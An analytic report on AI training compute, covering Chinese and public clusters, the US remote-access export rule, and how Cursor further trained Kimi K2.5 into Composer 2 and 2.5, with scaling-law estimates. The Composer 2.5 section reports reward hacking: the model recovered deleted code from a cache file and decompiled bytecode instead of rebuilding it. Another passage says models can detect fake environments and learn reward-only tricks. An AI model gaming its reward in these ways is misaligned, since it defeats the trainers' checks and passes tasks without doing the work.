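81,000 × 3.4 × 10^19 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP a day

A run of 10^25 FLOP would then take 3.6 days, and repeating Kimi K2.5's pretraining would take about two days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 36 days, compared with under three days on Colossus 2.

These times are optimistic. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably spend more time idle, and at 20% utilisation the times double to 7 and 72 days. Huawei also may not run the site as a single cluster. The chips are in three buildings in two separate zones, and the largest building has about 40,000 H100e. At 40% utilisation, that building alone would need a week for 10^25 FLOP and about 73 days for 10^26.

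Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for the compute it provides. Its 170 megawatts come to 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with 1,450 for an actual H100 and about 830 per H100e for Nvidia's newer GB200. China has plenty of power and can accept that, but it can't easily build many such sites at once, because Horinger's 81,000 H100e equal 9% of the compute Huawei will make in 2026.

So within a week, a Chinese company with access to this one site could give a leading open model more additional training than its developer originally gave it. Competing with the largest American training runs would be much harder, because a run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP) would occupy all three buildings for six months.

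### The American rule on rented compute

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, released a rule restricting the rental of compute abroad. It took effect on the 19th. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary in another country, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But that requirement did not apply when a Chinese company rented time on somebody else's chips, because no chips were sent to it. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

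*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the data centre will give "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. BIS says the aim is to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models on American chips.

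Officials will decide on applications case by case, so the requirement isn't a ban. It also covers chips that a data centre already has, so an owner that later starts to supply such customers in volume needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Systems that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users are exempt.

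BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. American companies that report their shipments are exempt from this requirement. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates and exempts transactions among approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

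According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) at one data centre or across linked data centres. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equated this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeated a figure of about 750 H100s or H200s.

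Both figures are right, but they refer to different chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second without sparsity, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and 12 million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same total is equivalent to 333 B200s.

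The definition also makes it easy to work out a year's training at the threshold. Dividing by 16 gives the speed in 16-bit arithmetic:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second

750,000 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year

A customer at the threshold could match the compute of Kimi K2.5's pretraining in a little over seven months and reach 10^25 FLOP in about a year, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. That is too slow for frontier pretraining, though the customer could still do a good deal of further training on a released model. The cluster that trained INTELLECT-3 had about two-thirds of the threshold capacity.

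It is less clear whether the rule will hold up. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027, and lawyers at Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the definition of linked data centres to be among the main points of dispute. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and threatened countermeasures.

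The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced and which would have introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced models. For now, American export policy concentrates on compute. A Chinese company can download any open model, and many open models come from China.

### Machines that governments own

Governments own very little AI compute compared with companies, but several own enough to train a released model further. The next table lists some of the largest public machines whose operators have published chip counts. The times assume that one project uses the whole machine at 40% utilisation.

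| Machine | Chips | H100e | To match Kimi K2.5's pretraining | To reach 10^25 FLOP | To reach 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| El Capitan, United States | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 4 days | 7 days | 66 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 7 days | 12 days | 4 months |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,128 Nvidia H200 | 6,100 | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | 1.3 years |
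| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5,400 | 1 month | 8 weeks | 1.5 years |

In about a month or less, each of the four could put as much compute into Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot AI used to pretrain it. Only El Capitan could add 10^26 FLOP within 90 days. None of the four has nearly as much compute as Horinger, let alone the largest American company sites.

A public supercomputer can handle a training run of this size. ETH Zurich and EPFL, two public universities in Switzerland, trained the open model Apertus on the national supercomputer Alps and released it in September 2025. The larger version is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5's pretraining. Apertus was much weaker than the leading open models of its time, partly because its makers had other goals, such as using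 only data they could document. A state that started from the best open weights would get further with the same compute.

The harder part is getting a whole machine for one project. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs El Capitan mainly for work on nuclear weapons, and the European, British and Japanese machines serve hundreds of research projects. If one project gets a tenth of Isambard-AI, matching Kimi K2.5's pretraining takes ten months instead of one. A government could quickly change these priorities for a national project, but a company that rents compute can't change its cloud provider's priorities.

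**European Union.** JUPITER is the largest supercomputer that the EU has co-funded with its member states. Three others, LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, together add about 13,000 H100e, but they are too far apart to work as one cluster. In April 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Even if these chips were no faster than an H100, one site would reach 10^26 FLOP in a month.

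**United Kingdom.** Isambard-AI accounts for most of the government's AI capacity. In January 2025, the government promised to expand its public AI compute at least twentyfold by 2030. If the world's stock keeps doubling about every nine months, it will grow twentyfold in a little over three years, so an expansion of only twentyfold would leave the government with a smaller share in 2030 than in 2025.

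**Gulf states.** In November 2025 the US government authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. That is about 88,000 H100e each, slightly more than Horinger, and enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in just over three days. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the brother of the UAE's president chairs G42. If companies like these count as part of the state, the Saudi government could own more AI compute than the US government. But its access depends on US licences, and the authorised maximum may differ from what the companies have installed.

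**India.** The government's IndiaAI Mission had gathered about 38,000 chips by late 2025. Private companies own them, and the government subsidises their use by start-ups and researchers. The chips include several older, slower types and are spread across many providers. The total is easily enough to retrain an open model, but a project would need a few thousand of the newer, faster chips in one place.

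**South Korea.** The government bought about 13,000 chips in 2025, mostly B200s, equal to roughly 26,000 H100e, and had private cloud companies install and run them. In October 2025 it also announced that it would get 50,000 of the more than 260,000 chips Nvidia promised the country. The rest go to companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver. Any one of those shares could retrain a leading open model within days.

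**United States.** In October 2025 the Energy Department and Nvidia announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If its chips match the B200's speed, Solstice would have about 230,000 H100e, five times as many as the department's El Capitan, and could perform 10^26 FLOP in 13 days. It would be larger than any other public machine mentioned here but only a fifth the size of Colossus 2.

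Most of these figures date from 2025, and some of the programmes have probably grown since. Even on these figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and the Gulf states could each retrain an open model like Kimi K2.5 with compute that the state owns or largely controls, and India could if it concentrated its chips. Retraining a model at the scale of Grok 4 would take about eleven months on El Capitan and about twenty on JUPITER.

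### Government power over private compute

Since companies own most chips, a government's legal power over those companies may matter more than the computers it owns. The strongest such power is requisition. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. A cloud company might therefore have to serve the government before its other customers. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the act to make AI developers report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

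China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources once it has declared a mobilisation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work at any time. State-owned telecom companies also run large computing centres, which the government can control as the owner. In Britain, ministers can requisition property through emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

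No government is publicly known to have taken over a training cluster under such laws. Courts might object to a takeover, especially in peacetime, and the government would need the engineers who run the cluster to cooperate. Countries differ greatly in how much compute they could obtain this way. With 1% of the compute on its territory, the US government would have about 140,000 H100e, three times as much compute as El Capitan. China's government would need about 7% of the compute on its territory to get the same amount.

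A government can also decide who may use chips that it neither owns nor hosts. The United States claims jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and the November rule extends this claim to whom data centres may serve. A Malaysian company with Nvidia chips in Malaysia may now need US permission to rent a large cluster to a Chinese laboratory. The US government can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips from that company, but it can't order the company to train a model.

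The threat works as long as the owner wants more American chips. It has little force for Huawei's chips in China, where American officials can't inspect anything and the buyers have few American chips to lose. Huawei's production is a small share of the world total, but it has extra value to the Chinese government because it is the part of the country's supply that is hardest for Washington to cut off.

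## How more training is added to a released model

A company or government with chips and a downloaded model usually adds training in two stages, first continued pretraining on new text and then reinforcement learning (RL). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is the most detailed public account of both stages. It explains how Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent, turned Kimi K2.5 into a programming model called Composer 2. Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, less than three months after Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5.

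### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining is the same procedure as the original pretraining, with different text and a much better starting point. The trainer cuts text into sequences of tokens, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The algorithm then computes the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that really came next:

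L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

The loss, L, is calculated from a sum over the T tokens in a batch of text. A token the model gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. The backward pass calculates how a small change in each weight would affect L. The algorithm then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers L and repeats the process with the next batch. The resulting model has the same size and structure as the base model and takes the same amount of compute to run.

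Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Further training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of new text, or about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Training on a trillion tokens would therefore take 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the compute Moonshot used for pretraining.

A model that sees only one kind of text for long enough tends to get worse at other things, so trainers usually mix in some general text. Cursor included web data but was willing to give up breadth. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano compares the weights to a storage drive with limited space, all of which Cursor wants to use for software engineering inside its own product. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger telling Bloomberg that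 Composer 2 won't help anyone do their taxes or write poems.

### Reinforcement learning

Continued pretraining teaches a model what code looks like, including wrong code. RL adds a signal about which code works. For an agent like Cursor's, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The trainer picks a task, such as fixing a bug, and sets up a virtual computer with the relevant files.
2. The model makes several separate attempts. Each attempt (a "rollout") is a whole working session, in which the model reads files, runs commands, edits code and reads the results, often over dozens of turns.
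3. A program scores each finished attempt, for instance by running tests. Sometimes another language model does the scoring.
4. The algorithm compares each score with the average for that task and adjusts the weights.

The comparison in step 4 gives each attempt an "advantage":

A_i = r_i − (average of all r for this task)

where r_i is the reward for attempt i. The algorithm then changes the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, 4 of them pass and a pass earns a reward of 1. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all 16 pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, although the attempts cost as much compute as before. RL therefore needs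 tasks that the model solves sometimes, and it needs harder ones as the model improves.

Many RL recipes divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards. Cursor's team left this step out because it turns tiny differences in style into large updates when all attempts at a task are equally correct.

**Where the FLOP go.** Per active parameter and token, writing an attempt takes about two operations and learning from it takes six, so generating the attempts accounts for a quarter of the total of eight. If 16 attempts at one task run to 100,000 tokens each, then for Kimi K2.5

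generating: 2 × 32 × 10^9 × 1.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP

updating: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 1.6 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^17 FLOP

The same 4.1 × 10^17 FLOP is enough for continued pretraining on about 2.1 million tokens. The model learns from predicting each of those tokens, while the RL round gives it 16 scores to learn from.

The count leaves out the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the session, and in sessions of 100,000 tokens it can exceed everything the formula counts. The virtual computers also need many ordinary processors, which a FLOP total doesn't include.

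Generating attempts uses a larger share of the chips than of the FLOP. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch weights from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, the company that ran the generation for Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that people conventionally use a third of an RL cluster for training and two-thirds for inference. If inference accounts for a quarter of the FLOP, each inference chip in such a cluster does about a sixth as much arithmetic as each training chip.

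Cassano called it a myth that RL inherently needs so much inference. He blamed badly optimised open-source software and said that, in theory, well-run inference needs only a third as many chips as training, which matches the ratio of two operations for inference to six for training. But this is a theoretical best case, and Fireworks sells the optimised inference.

RL changes a model's weights very little at each step. Cursor's trainer may adjust all of Composer's parameters, and the full model is about a terabyte, but the compressed difference between one version and the next is only a few gigabytes, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Dzhulgakov gives a higher figure, about a twentieth of the full model. Either is small enough for Cursor to send an update across the world in minutes, while a training step takes five to fifteen minutes.

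Cursor could therefore keep the training in one cluster and generate the attempts in smaller clusters in the United States and Europe. It also borrowed the chips that served its previous model, Composer 1.5, when few customers were using that model. Cassano said one reason for this arrangement was that very large clusters are scarce. Prime Intellect had tried dividing the work the same way with INTELLECT-2, on a much smaller scale.

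### Why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5

Cursor compared three open models: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V3.2. It ignored their scores as coding agents, because RL can change those drastically, and tested for what RL is less likely to add.

| Base model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Error in tracking file edits (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's own code (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
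| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

Sanger wrote on X that Kimi K2.5 was the strongest on tests based on perplexity, a measure derived from the loss. The table doesn't fully support this, since DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the loss and on tracking edits. Kimi K2.5 had a clear lead only on knowledge. Cursor's researchers say they chose it because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on their systems. All three models were free to download, so Cursor could choose among the results of three companies' pretraining.

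### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Continued pretraining had three phases. The first used most of the compute, and Cursor trained the model on sequences of 32,000 tokens from a mix dominated by code. A shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long sessions. The last was a short round of fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. The team measured the loss on Cursor's own private code, which the base model can't have been trained on. The loss kept falling in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further drop of the same size took more training than the one before.

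To test whether a lower loss produces a better agent, Cursor used a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. The team made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same short fine-tuning and the same RL run. The lower a version's loss was before RL, the higher its reward was after a fixed number of RL steps.

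Rush concludes in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of the work, that better base knowledge reliably makes a better agent. Three versions of one small model are limited evidence for such a general claim. The experiment also measured the reward after equal numbers of steps, so the versions with less pretraining might have caught up in a longer run. Still, the result is direct evidence that the two stages add to each other, and it helps explain why Cursor added continued pretraining, which earlier Composer models lacked.

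Cursor tried to make the RL stage as close as possible to real use. The model worked with the same tools as the finished product, connected to a copy of Cursor's servers, and each attempt ran on its own virtual machine. Cursor can run hundreds of thousands of these machines in one cluster. Cassano said realism matters because the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then learns tricks that earn reward only there.

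The team never trained on the same task twice, and it chose harder tasks more often later in the run. When a session exceeded the amount of text the model can process at once, the model summarized its work and continued from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the code. Cassano said that sessions in training can reach millions of tokens this way.

The reward had other parts besides correctness. Cursor hasn't published the full formula, but it included scores for coding style and communication and a penalty for effort:

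C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The penalty for each additional unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), where x is a weighted count of the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q are settings. This penalty shrinks as x grows, so one unnecessary step adds a larger penalty in a quick fix than in a task that takes hundreds of steps. The team had to add further rewards during the run when the model developed odd habits. At one point it began to put long stretches of its reasoning into code comments, and at another it came close to using only the command line.

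### What Composer 2 gained

The table compares Composer 2 with the unmodified base model and with two of the strongest closed models of the time. Where a model's developer reported a different figure from Cursor's, the developer's figure is in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
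| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 (65.4) | 75.8 (77.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 (75.1) | 76.8 |

Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' real working sessions and has kept it private. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug fixes in several programming languages, are public. Cursor ran most of the public tests itself, inside its own "harness", the software that connects a model to its tools. It took Opus 4.6's score of 58.0 from Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard.

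The gain over the base model, Kimi K2.5, is 25 points on CursorBench, 11 to 14 on Terminal-Bench and 1 to 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The last two are ranges because sources give different scores for Kimi K2.5. The added training helped most on CursorBench, the test closest to it. Part of that 25-point gain probably comes from practice with Cursor's tools, which Kimi K2.5 had never used.

A test like CursorBench has advantages over public tests. Its tasks require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in the two public sets of bug fixes Cursor examined, and its instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Public tests also leak into training data. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 moved from well behind Opus 4.6 to roughly level with it, and familiarity with Cursor's product is less likely to explain that result. Cursor also reports that RL raised the best result among several attempts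 as well as the average, which is relevant to whether RL adds abilities or only brings out existing ones.

### Composer 2.5

Two months later, on 18 May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5. Cursor built it on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Its continued pretraining used the Muon optimiser instead of Composer 2's AdamW. That suggests Cursor went back to Moonshot's weights and repeated the first stage rather than continuing to train Composer 2.

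The RL stage changed in two main ways. The first change addressed the sparse signal, since one bad step hardly affects the final score in a session of several hundred thousand tokens. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor now inserted a short hint at that point in the record, such as a list of the available tools, and computed the probabilities the model would have given with the hint. It then trained the model towards those probabilities at that step, without the hint.

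Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, because by then the model was solving most of its training problems. In one method, an agent takes a working program with many tests and deletes a feature, leaving the rest working. The model's task is to rebuild the feature, and the original tests determine the reward. No human has to write these tasks, so Cursor can make more of them by using more compute.

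But the stronger model found ways to avoid doing the work. It once reverse-engineered the format of a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's signature, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. If a trainer misses such shortcuts, some of the compute it pays for teaches the model to cheat.

| Model | CursorBench 3.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
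| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 79.8 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8 (default setting 61.6) | 69.4 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3 (default setting 59.2) | 82.7 | 77.8 |

Composer 2 scores 52.2 here and 61.3 above because CursorBench became harder between the two results. The public scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from their developers.

The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Composer 2.5 a score of 63 on its index for coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own developer's software and at high effort settings. Composer 2.5's fast version cost $0.44 per task, while Opus 4.7 cost $4.14. On this independent test, Composer 2.5 is also close to the leading closed models in its speciality, though a few points further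 behind than on CursorBench.

### How much compute Cursor added

Cursor has published shares of its models' training compute but no totals. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, wrote on X on 20 March 2026 that the base accounted for "~1/4" of the compute spent on the final Composer 2 model, and attributed the rest to Cursor's own training. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reproduces the post. The Decoder reported the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which would leave out RL, but Robinson wrote "compute". For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page puts the share of additional training and RL at 85%. Nobody outside the company has verified either number.

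If one knows the compute of the base, the totals follow:

total = base compute ÷ base's share of the total

The main uncertainty is how many tokens to count for the base model. Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in an updated version, gives about 15 trillion for K2.5. Moonshot describes K2.5 as K2 with more pretraining, so the two figures should be added. Synopticon Research, a much less authoritative source, calls K2.5 a full re-pretrain, in which case only the 15 trillion would count.

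| | Base: 15 trillion tokens | Base: 30.5 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 pretraining | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Composer 2, total | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Added by Cursor | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, total | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Added by Cursor | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |

The figures in the right-hand column are more likely. Regardless of the token count, Cursor's own training grew from 3 times the base in Composer 2 to about 5.7 times in Composer 2.5, an increase of 90%.

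Robinson's "~1/4" is a rounded figure. If the base's true share was between 20% and 30%, the total for Composer 2 is between 2.0 and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP on the larger token count. Sanger described the added training as "a 4x scale-up". That could mean either that the total was four times the base, which matches Robinson's figure, or that Cursor added four times the base, which would make the base's share 20%.

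Adding 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training is physically plausible. Doing so in the eleven weeks between the beginning of January and 19 March would take about 6,700 H100s at 40% utilisation, or more if Moonshot released the model late in January. Cassano said that Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs, and it trained on Nvidia's B300, which is much faster than an H100. At $3 per H100-hour, the added training would cost about $37 million. Synopticon Research estimates $26 million to $35 million using a different method.

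Cursor's use of so much compute is harder to explain. Cassano described the continued pretraining as almost on the scale of pretraining. If that means 15 trillion tokens, it took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves about 1.5 × 10^25 for RL. At eight operations per active parameter per token, that is enough for nearly 60 trillion tokens of attempts. With 16 attempts of 100,000 tokens each per task, Cursor would have needed about 36 million tasks, since it never repeats one. Longer sessions, more attempts per task (Dzhulgakov mentioned 128 as a possibility) and the compute used by attention would greatly reduce that number, perhaps to a few million.

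Another explanation is that Cursor measures "compute" in chip-hours or money rather than FLOP. This could shift the totals either way. Generating attempts uses chips inefficiently, so an hour of RL contains fewer operations than an hour of pretraining. But Cursor's chips are several times as fast as the H800s on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, so an hour on them can contain more. Moonshot also gave K2.5 its own post-training, which isn't in the estimate of the base but which Cursor may have included. The totals in the table could therefore be wrong by about a factor of two, on top of the uncertainty about tokens.

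These figures also cover only the final model, not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs use less than half of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open models, as they do at OpenAI. If Cursor is similar, the whole project used more than twice the compute shown in the table.

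### How unusual Composer is

Few developers of derived models publish enough to calculate the added share, and those who do measure it in different ways.

| Derived model | Base | Added training | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 147,000 chip-hours after 2.8 million | 5% |
| Code Llama, up to 34 billion parameters (2023) | Llama 2 | 0.5 trillion tokens after 2 trillion | 20% |
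| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | GLM-4.5-Air | About 1 × 10^24 FLOP after 1.7 × 10^24 | Up to 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Kimi K2 | 15 trillion tokens after 15.5 trillion | 49% |
| Composer 2 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's statement | About 75% |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's statement | 85% |

DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning (RL) on open weights famous. DeepSeek reported that the added training took only 512 chips for less than two weeks, plus some data preparation. Meta made Code Llama by continued pretraining on code, much like the first stage of Composer. For INTELLECT-3, the added compute is the earlier estimate, which assumes 40% utilisation. That utilisation is probably too high for RL, so the true share of added compute is likely to be lower. The base compute figure assumes 12 billion active parameters and the 23 trillion tokens that Z.ai reported for the GLM-4.5 family.

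Composer is the only case in the table in which an outside company claims to have added more compute than the original developer used. DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot were training their own earlier models further, and had the original data and staff. Kimi K2.5 shows that a large second round of pretraining is possible, but Moonshot had those advantages.

There may be other cases that nobody has disclosed. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), only after users spotted references to Kimi did the company confirm that it was the base model. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and said, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that the use was part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks.

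## How far added training raises capability

Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further, bringing its total training compute to four times the original for Composer 2 and nearly seven times for Composer 2.5, and scores rose both times. Researchers have fitted formulas to many training runs to predict how long such gains continue. Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) need different formulas, but model size limits what further training can achieve in both.

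### Why a fixed size sets a limit in pretraining

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss is the prediction error defined earlier. E is the error that would remain even for an enormous model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

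Training a downloaded model further without changing its structure leaves its parameter count, N, the same. Increasing the amount of training text, D, shrinks only the B/D^b term, so the loss can approach E + A/N^a but can't fall below it.

The Swiss model Apertus is a convenient example because it is dense. For its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.084 ≈ 1.857

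and more text would change the result as follows:

| Training text | Total compute | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.857 |
| 150 trillion | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.818 |
| 1,500 trillion | 6.3 × 10^26 | 1.797 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.773 |

By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, training Apertus on ten times its 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss by 0.040, and another tenfold increase would lower it by only 0.021. Unlimited text would lower it by at most 0.084. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and by the same formula, increasing that to 15 trillion lowers the loss by 0.079. Unlimited further text would therefore help about as much as that roughly tenfold increase.

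These numbers show the shape of the curve and shouldn't be used to predict the loss of a current model. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to dense models with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and Apertus was trained on thirty times as much text as any of them. A mixture of experts like Kimi K2.5 has both a total and an active parameter count, but the formula takes only one. The coefficients are also in doubt. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that they fit the original data poorly, and estimated new ones. With the new coefficients, unlimited text would lower Apertus's loss by only 0.032, so Apertus is closer to the limit set by its size than the original coefficients implied.

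Added training has more room to help in a speciality, because the base model has seen less of the relevant text. The loss on Cursor's own code fell steadily, and the run ended before the curve visibly bent. The fall can't continue forever, because the loss can't drop below zero.

### What a larger model costs

Under the same formula, a model with ten times Apertus's parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would use 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times Apertus's compute, and reach a loss of 1.772. That is marginally lower than a model of Apertus's size could reach with any amount of text. With the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, ten times Apertus's compute would be enough to go below the limit for that size, if spent on a model with four times the parameters and two and a half times the text.

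One way to raise a released model's capability is to enlarge it and train it further. In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) took two copies of the open model Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, removed eight layers from each and stacked the rest into a 48-layer model. The result was worse than the original at first but recovered with continued pretraining. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Puigcerver and colleagues (2022) turned dense models into mixtures of experts by copying parts of each layer several times and letting the copies diverge during training. After further training with about half of the original pretraining compute, the enlarged models outperformed the dense ones.

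The copying itself takes almost no compute, but processing each later token takes more than before. Doubling Kimi K2.5's active parameters to 64 billion would raise the compute needed to train on 15 trillion tokens from 2.9 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the cost from about $6 million to about $12 million at $3 per H100-hour. The method also seems to lose its advantage at large compute budgets, where Liew, Kato and Takase found that it becomes less efficient (*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, 2025).

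The alternative is to train a new model from scratch, and how much the extra pretraining matters depends on the developer's budget. The university in the earlier table could complete less than a sixth of Kimi K2.5's pretraining in 90 days, so it can hardly do without released weights. For Cursor, the base was 15% of the compute in Composer 2.5. In a run ten times as large, it would be 1.5%, or about $13 million out of $800 million. A developer at that scale saves very little of its compute by starting from released weights, and it has to accept someone else's choice of N. To train from scratch, though, it needs its own pretraining data and people with the expertise to run the project, which are often harder to get than the compute.

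### Cursor's larger model

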